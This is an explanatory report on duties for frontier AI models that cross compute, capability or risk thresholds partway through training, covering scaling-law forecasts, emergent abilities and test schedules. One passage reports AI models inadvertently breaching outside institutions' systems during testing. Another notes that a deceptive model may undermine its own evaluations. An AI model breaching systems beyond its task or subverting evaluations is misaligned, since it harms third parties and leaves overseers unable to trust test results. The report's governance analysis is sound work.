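# Obligations for AI models that cross a risk threshold partway through training

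## What does it mean to cross a risk threshold partway through training?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current technology. A developer trains one for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, until the model performs well on large bodies of data and on set tasks. Some laws, and AI companies' own safety policies, attach duties to models that pass a threshold, which may be an amount of computation, a specified dangerous ability or a level of estimated harm.

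Training is gradual, so a model can cross a risk threshold before it is finished. At that point, no customer has used it and the developer can still stop training. But the developer also knows less about the model than it will later, because test results from an unfinished model are provisional and the model may be more capable a week later.

### The stages of a training run

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken the most computation. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Later safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and follow the developer's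 rules of conduct. These stages aren't strictly separate, and a developer may alternate between RL and safety training several times.

Throughout the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A checkpoint is a working model. Staff can test it, use it, resume training from it after a hardware failure, or return to it if later training goes wrong.

Later stages of training now contribute more to a model's abilities than they used to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* traces much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, and describes a "massive shift" since then towards large amounts of RL. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of gains came from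 later training alone. This is an outside reading of OpenAI's work, and the same analysts expect pretraining to matter again. If they are even roughly right, a dangerous ability can appear late in a run, long after the largest block of computation is over. It can also appear before safety training has caught up, which leaves a checkpoint with most of the finished model's abilities and few of its refusals.

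### Why danger can come before release

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The developer cannot recover the copies. The thief does not need the finished model, because they can adapt a checkpoint stolen partway through training by fine-tuning it, which means training it for a short further round. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found provisions on securing weights in eleven of them.

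A company can also use a model internally well before it sells access. Staff may use a checkpoint to write code or run experiments, often with access to systems that customers can't reach. An error or deliberate misuse can then do damage while the model is still officially in development.

A model can also cause harm through its own actions. In RL and in testing, models run programs and use tools, and the barriers around them can fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged, within two weeks, inadvertently breaching the systems of several outside institutions while testing their models. One of these was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A rule that took effect only at release would have come too late to prevent this harm, because it happened during testing.

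OpenAI similarly concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August 2026, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of plans for release. The company has since begun to rewrite that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

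### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk".

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) without human help, or if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. Developers check whether a model has crossed a threshold by running capability evaluations and comparing the results with the threshold's description.

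The remaining kind of threshold limits the estimated risk itself, expressed as the likelihood of harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found no AI company with a clear limit of this sort, so it takes its real examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A limit for AI might set how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, developers define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add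 risk estimates.

A developer can know from its plan whether a run will pass a compute threshold, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of training data. To find out whether the model will pass a threshold based on abilities, the developer has to test it or forecast the result from smaller models and earlier checkpoints. Estimated risk is even harder to predict because it also depends on facts outside the company, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. Because these facts change, the same model could carry different risks in different years.

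Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is what matters and that nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. They recommend using risk limits to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model.

### A worked example

The usual estimate of pretraining computation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

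where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model (for this purpose, the same thing as its weights). The 6 covers two passes through the model for every token, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) sets out. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about 2 operations per parameter. In the backward pass the software works out how each parameter should change, which accounts for the other 4.

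A developer planning to train a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion) over 100 days can calculate in advance when the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The full run will use 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread evenly, that is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the total will pass 10^25 after 27.8 days, on day 28. The model will then have processed about 4.2 trillion tokens and have 72 days of pretraining left.

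The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, researchers count the active ones. The formula also omits RL, in which the model generates attempts and then learns from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts 8 operations per parameter for each RL token, 2 for generating and 6 for training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass through a reference model used for comparison, which brings the figure to about 10.

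These details can decide whether a run crosses the threshold at all. Suppose the developer of the same 400-billion-parameter model stops pretraining at 3.75 trillion tokens, when the total is 9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the lower rate of 3.2 × 10^12 operations per token, roughly 310 billion tokens of RL would take the total past the threshold. At the higher rate, it would take 250 billion, but the model would never cross if RL did not count.

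The assumption of a constant rate also fails once RL begins. In its estimates of what companies spend on training, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same chips would add operations half as fast in RL as in pretraining. A developer that projected the crossing from its pretraining rate would therefore predict too early a date.

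### How good a stand-in for risk is computation?

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue mainly from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computation. In these formulas, loss (the model's prediction error) falls as training computation rises. Lower loss, in turn, tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that computation is easy to calculate, and that a developer can estimate it early enough to tighten security against theft before training starts. Outsiders such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test while losing little real ability, but cutting computation makes the model worse if the method stays the same. The threshold also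 spares small firms, because computation costs money. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

Computation is an imperfect measure of risk. It correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Some abilities seem to improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

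Critics doubt that training computation is a reliable measure of risk. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation each year, so a fixed threshold comes to correspond to more capable models. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to obtain similar abilities with far less computation. A finished model often does better when it uses more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them count training computation and none attaches a duty to computation used in answering.

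Heim and Koessler want to use the compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and testing. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. They also expect regulators to adjust the threshold as methods change, so much of this criticism does not apply to their position. Even *Beyond Training* keeps compute thresholds for initial screening.

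The paper advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining's computation and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. That reason is now weaker, because the figures predate most of the shift to large-scale RL. The paper also reports that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. In the worked example, a model that finished pretraining at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained on 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP or more, and a count of pretraining alone would miss the whole difference.

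The compute count is therefore useful for choosing which training runs to watch, but it is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous, because nothing in particular happens to the model when it crosses the threshold on day 28.

### How a developer learns of a crossing

Developers come to know of a crossing in three ways, and the time they have to prepare differs greatly between them.

A crossing is expected if the developer foresees it before the run starts. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run is a clear example, because its planned compute exceeds the EU's threshold. A developer can also expect a capability crossing if results from earlier models point to it clearly enough, but that forecast may be wrong. In both cases, the developer has weeks or months to notify whoever needs to know and put safeguards in place.

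In a changed forecast, the developer begins the run expecting no crossing, then comes to expect one during training. The developer may change its plan, for example by adding enough RL to push a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model over the threshold. Or an early checkpoint may perform better than the scaling law predicted, so the developer expects the model to acquire a dangerous ability sooner. The model has not yet crossed the threshold, but the developer has less time to prepare.

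In a discovered crossing, a test shows that the model may already be over the threshold. This is always possible with a capability threshold, but should happen with a compute threshold only if the developer has kept poor records of the compute used. The test result may also be unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the model did cross, the exact moment is unknown. It may have been between the last checkpoint that tested below the threshold and the first that tested above it, and staff may have worked with the model under the weaker safeguards in the meantime. The model may also have crossed earlier, if the earlier tests did too little to bring out what it could do. In that case, the checkpoint that passed them was already over the threshold, and better testing later revealed this.

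## How well can developers predict what a model will be able to do before training ends?

Developers forecast the results of a large training run by training a series of small models in the same way, measuring how performance changes with computation, and extending the trend to the size of the planned run. This works well for loss, the model's average prediction error, but is less reliable for the particular abilities that capability thresholds describe.

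### Fitting a scaling law

To measure loss, a developer takes text the model has not trained on and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 1.95 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a common form of scaling law:

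L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training computation. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable.

The developer begins with small runs, for example at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. A fitting program then searches for the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the four losses. To test the curve, the developer can fit it without the 10^22 run and see whether it predicts that run's loss. Finally, the developer puts the planned run's computation into the formula to predict its loss.

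Suppose the floor is 1.70 and the four small models have losses of 2.70, 2.50, 2.34 and 2.212. These losses exceed the floor by 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.512, so each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the excess. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run from the earlier example uses 10^3.56 times as much computation as the largest small run. Its forecast excess is 0.512 × 0.8^3.56, or about 0.23, which gives a loss of 1.93.

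Now suppose the slope is slightly wrong, and beyond 10^22 FLOP each tenfold increase in computation leaves 82% of the excess instead of 80%. The final loss is then 1.95, only about 1% above the forecast of 1.93. But the model would need about 10^26 FLOP to reach 1.93, almost three times the planned computation. A small error in the loss forecast can therefore mean a large error about when the model reaches a given level of performance.

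*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) predicted the loss of the larger models in Pythia, an open family of language models, from the smaller ones. Including a floor on the loss gave an average error of 5.9% on one text benchmark. Leaving it out raised the error to 22%, because the predicted loss then fell too fast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that any uncertainty about the slope makes the forecast less certain with each further power of ten beyond the small runs. A change in the data or the training method can also change the curve itself, and developers cannot tell from the fitted formula that this will happen.

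### The record on loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) began the modern work. It found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a very large model on relatively little data.

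Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion from more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it, separates the two:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the floor on loss. To test the prediction, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Both groups had found smooth trends in loss but gave developers conflicting advice, so a good fit doesn't guarantee correct conclusions.

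Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, without using any partial results from the training run. It based the prediction on small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate but gave no percentage error.

Later tests do report the size of their errors. *Skaling* (2026) used a new formula to predict the loss of 112 training runs from runs that used less computation. Its average error was 0.60%, and the Chinchilla formula's was about four times as large. *Predict before you train* (2026) made forecasts for five models that used up to 113 times the computation of the largest run used to fit its formula, and every forecast was within 1%. Those models were for particle physics, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than for any forecast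 about language models.

Predicting loss to within around 1% is impressive, but in the worked example an error of that size corresponded to an almost threefold difference in computation. Developers who use loss to estimate when a model will cross a threshold will have that larger error in their estimates.

### From loss to abilities

Loss changes smoothly because it averages a graded measurement from every token in a huge body of text. An ability such as exploiting an unknown software flaw depends on a tiny part of what the model has learned, and tests of it usually record only success or failure. Small models nearly always fail these tests, so their scores show no trend that developers could extend to larger models. Later training and better tools can also raise the finished model's score without changing the pretraining loss.

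The GPT-4 report shows how far a developer could get in 2023. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its computation. It worked with the average logarithm of the pass rate, which was smoother than the pass rate itself:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

Here α and k are positive constants, and the left side shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

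OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every model in the fit to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. This is a serious gap for safety, since the dangerous abilities a developer is trying to foresee will often be ones its small models never display.

Some trends also reversed. Earlier models got worse as they grew on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Extending that trend would have led developers to expect GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

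*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method that Meta used to forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model. Staff first related training computation to the probability that a model gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. They then related that probability to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The first step used small training runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, while the second also included finished models from the Llama 2 family. The largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs, and the forecast of its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions was only slightly too low.

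*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) built on Meta's method and trained a model with eight times as much computation as the largest model used to fit its prediction curves. The loss and the benchmark score both matched those curves. These successes were on ordinary benchmarks, where smaller models already gave a usable signal.

How well loss predicts ability also depends on the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work showing that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their size or design differs, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer who adds more computer code to the next model's data can be less sure that the same loss will mean similar abilities.

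### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If this is true of dangerous abilities, a developer could test a long series of smaller models and still get no warning.

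Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability might come from how researchers measure performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their argument that accuracy can jump because it counts each answer as right or wrong, while the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly over the same range.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly if evaluators record only completed tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who scores each step will see the model improving before it can complete the task reliably.

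This is a good argument for scoring the steps, but it is less reassuring about risk, because the jump in completed tasks is real for anyone who wants the whole task done. In a test of 100 attempts, the first model would probably score zero.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid curve, which they could predict from smaller models. They also used simpler tests to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that acts through tools over many steps.

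*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often such regularity occurs by checking whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

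They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common-sense questions, for instance, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean line. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. In another case, the trend disappeared because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

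The 39% figure describes the shape of the trend and does not measure how far off a forecast would be. Lourie and colleagues used data from two existing projects and acknowledge that better methods may overcome the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes, on the wider dispute, that well-chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) studied Delphi, an open series of models trained the same way with increasing amounts of computation. On a benchmark of school math problems, the models scored near zero until 10^22 FLOP, but the model trained with 10^23 FLOP solved 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP forecast a score 13 percentage points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved the forecast.

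To predict a large model's score from small models that would otherwise score zero, researchers made the test problems easier by a controlled amount. They gave a small model part of a worked solution, or combined its next-token choices with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. The small models then scored above zero, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one formula to computation and help, then set the help to zero to predict the large model's unaided score. With the stronger-model version, the forecast from runs of up to 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the actual score. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

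This is the most promising answer so far to the problem of zero scores, but it requires a worked solution or a stronger model. A developer could probably write hints for attacks on known software flaws, but would find it much harder to write them for a kind of attack nobody has yet devised.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Much of a recent model's ability comes from RL, for which the pretraining laws were not designed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a formula that would do the same job. They settled on a sigmoid:

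R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A developer estimates these values from the early part of a run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they are unstable, and then extends the curve.

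Researchers fitted a formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the estimated performance ceiling.

These forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, while the forecast of GPT-4's loss extended 10,000 times. They also depend on the training method staying the same. In one early version of the method, running the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a change several times larger than the error margin. A team that made such a fix halfway through a run would need a new forecast.

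The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest case. Khatri and colleagues also saw gains on an outside mathematics competition, but with small batches of training problems, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on familiar material kept rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks, fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extending them to step 350, at nearly twice the computation. Mathematics scores followed the forecast, but the forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

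Longer forecasts have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its formulas at 10 to 100 times more computation in Craftax, a game used for research. The forecasts were accurate, though no single straight-line trend described all of training. A game with fixed rules is very different from a language model learning to attack computer networks, so the result may not carry over.

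### Forecasting from a run already under way

Once training has begun, a developer can forecast from the model's own checkpoints as well as from small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) did this for the later training of an open 7-billion-parameter model. The method replaces accuracy with a smoother substitute measure, fits a trend to that measure over the first half of the checkpoints, and extends the trend to the rest. The average error was 3.8% of the range that the measure covered during training. The measure also ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order as accuracy did.

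Developers can also look for changes inside the model that come before the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined checkpoints of small Pythia models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, as they learned to continue a repeated sequence. This ability relies on one component that keeps track of the previous token and another that finds and copies the earlier pattern. After about 1.07 billion tokens, the first component's activity had risen to roughly ten times its starting level, but the model could still hardly copy. The copying ability had appeared abruptly by the next public checkpoint.

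Here researchers already understood the mechanism and knew which component to watch. For dangerous abilities in large models, there is usually no such list.

A more practical method is to fine-tune existing models on the relevant task, which brings out an ability earlier than ordinary training would. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Snell and colleagues used this method in 2024 to predict, from small models alone, whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Forecasts of loss extend much further, but a fourfold increase still covers a good part of one training run.

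### Agents and rare behaviour

Company thresholds mostly cover the abilities of AI agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They fitted each method to older models, used it to predict how the best newer models would score on six general benchmarks, and repeated this for successively later periods.

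| What the forecast starts from | Predicting the benchmark directly | Going through user ratings | Going through a combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The numbers are typical errors in percentage points (root mean square errors), and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they are based on few models. In the two-step methods, release date gave more accurate predictions than computation, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Release date is useful for forecasting progress across the industry, but a developer in the middle of a training run needs to predict what one particular model will be able to do.

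They then applied the user-rating method to agents. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with a simple set of tools and instructions, and 87% with the best available ones. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The gap between the two software forecasts reflects one they had already seen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. That difference in elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability) changed the score by far more than the typical forecasting error.

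In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer could foresee rare failures without making enough requests to observe them. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a small test but comply once in a very large number of uses.

Researchers estimated the probability p that each request would produce a harmful answer, even when p was tiny. Among the most dangerous requests, they found that −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, extending the line predicts a chance of about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

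The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

This forecast covers more uses of the same model, not the effects of further training. It is still relevant to an unfinished model, since employees and automated systems may send a checkpoint far more requests than its testers did. Jones and colleagues also assume that real requests resemble the test requests, which is not true when an attacker changes methods after a refusal.

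### When the industry trend changes

A developer can also check its forecast against the pace of progress across the field. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The pace for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year.

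Someone using the slower pace to make a forecast in September 2024 would have started from about 133, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and predicted a best score of about 143 by June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The slower trend described the models it covered reasonably well, but developers had changed how they trained models.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best-fitting break in the trend is in April 2024, when progress became 90% faster. Epoch AI could identify that break only after enough new models had appeared. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to check.

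The trend may have broken again with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above the line through its predecessors, according to a summary of the company's analysis in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The trend after the break was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as before, depending on which earlier model the analysts took as the turning point. This wide range suggests that they could detect an acceleration but didn't know its size. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

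Even a finished model's capabilities can't be measured exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to almost half a year of progress at the recent pace.

### The chance that a run will cross

A forecast should therefore include a probability, even when the best estimate lies well beyond the end of training. Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model expects it to acquire a dangerous ability at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6.3 × 10^25. The run is due to end well before that point, but the developer should still estimate the probability that the model will acquire the ability during training.

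Now give the forecast a standard error of 0.4 in log10 units, which means that it is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. The planned end is 10^25.556. Its distance from the expected crossing, in standard errors, is

(25.556 − 25.8) / 0.4 = −0.61

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on the logarithmic scale, the chance of a crossing before the run ends is 27%. With a standard error of 0.8, it is 38%. Greater uncertainty raises the chance here because the best estimate puts the crossing after the end of the run, and a wider spread of errors puts more of the possible crossings before the end.

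The standard errors are assumptions. None of the studies above measured how accurately developers can predict when a dangerous ability will appear in a frontier model, so a developer would have to estimate the standard error from its own past forecasts. The example also treats 3.6 × 10^25 as the total for the whole run, so adding RL afterwards would raise the chance.

A safety buffer deals with this uncertainty by triggering duties early. With a fourfold buffer, the developer treats a quarter of the forecast computation, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as the threshold. The planned total is more than twice that, so the developer flags the run before it starts. At the steady rate in the earlier example, training will reach the buffer point on day 44 of 100.

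| | Standard error of 0.4 | Standard error of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, as a multiple of computation | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Chance of crossing before the run ends | 27% | 38% |
| Chance that the model has already crossed by day 44 | 7% | 23% |
| Buffer that would cut this last chance to 5% | 4.5-fold | 21-fold |

A fourfold buffer is therefore reasonable if the forecast is as good as the first column assumes, but much too small if it is as poor as the second column assumes. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method has also worked across a fourfold gap in computation. The full run uses only 2.3 times the computation used by day 44, so a developer could apply that method to the day-44 checkpoint to update the forecast.

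The buffer has to cover forecasting error, the model's improvement between tests, and the time it takes to build safeguards. Weak elicitation can use up the whole buffer by itself. As the previous section noted, improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in computation. If the developer based its forecast on models without those improvements, even a fivefold effect would move the expected crossing to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the run would reach after 35 days, before the buffer point.

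### What a forecast can justify

How accurate a forecast must be depends on the decision it is used for. If training runs of a certain kind have a 27% chance of crossing the threshold, a duty applied to all of them will be unnecessary about 73% of the time. The duty is still worth imposing if missing a crossing would be more than 2.7 times as harmful as imposing the duty needlessly (0.73 divided by 0.27). If the chance is 7%, missing a crossing would have to be more than about 13 times as harmful.

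A duty to notify easily passes this test, because a notice takes little effort and the developer can correct it later. Compute thresholds require hardly any forecasting, and EU law already requires a notice once a developer knows that a run will pass one. For a dangerous ability, the notice should give the expected crossing and its range of error, because saying only that the developer expects no crossing would leave out the 27%.

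Testing takes more staff time and computation, but a forecast of this quality also justifies a duty to test. Testing also provides evidence about an existing model instead of a guess about a future one. The forecast is best used to decide which training runs need early tests and when to run the first one.

A duty to stop is much harder to base on a forecast alone. If every developer in this position had to stop, roughly three runs in four would stop for a crossing that was not going to happen, and developers would have a reason to produce optimistic forecasts. Developers should usually continue to the buffer point and test there. The exception is a run whose safeguards would take longer to prepare than the time left before a plausible crossing. A test on day 44 might then reveal the danger before the developer could contain it, so even a 27% chance of a crossing can justify pausing training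 until the safeguards are ready.

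## When should an unfinished model be tested, and how far can the results be trusted?

Developers can use forecasts to decide which training runs to watch, but they have to test a partly trained model to find out what it can already do. They have scheduled these tests in four ways: whenever computation has grown by a set multiple, on fixed dates, at the end of each training stage, and whenever a quick warning test gives an unusual result.

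### How long a test takes

The choice of schedule depends partly on how long the tests take. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a range of tests. The quickest compares the new model with an earlier one on automated benchmarks and takes days. A "bottleneck" assessment checks for a skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work, and takes a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people work through a long part of an attack in a safe form, some with the model's help and some without. These simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

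Some tests can wait until training is over. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can test for it shortly before release. Other abilities call for earlier tests because a model could be stolen or act autonomously during training, and a deceptive model may undermine the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage risks during development.

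### Testing at each multiple of computation

The best-known testing schedules use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts a threefold increase in computation combined with a threefold gain in efficiency as a ninefold increase in effective compute.

Developers test at fixed multiples of training computation because, under scaling laws, each such increase should improve a model by about the same amount. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, for example, should help about as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26. But a training run adds computation at a roughly steady rate, so the tests get further and further apart in time.

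The table applies several rules to the 100-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier sections, with the last test on the final day. The right-hand column uses the earlier forecast, which gave a 27% chance that the model would gain the dangerous ability before the run ended (with a standard error of 0.4).

| Rule | Last test days | Computation in the last gap | Chance of crossing in the last gap |
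|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixfold rise | 3, 17, 100 | 83% | 27% |
| Every fourfold rise | 6, 25, 100 | 75% | 25% |
| Every twofold rise | 25, 50, 100 | 50% | 18% |
| Every 20 days | 60, 80, 100 | 20% | 7% |

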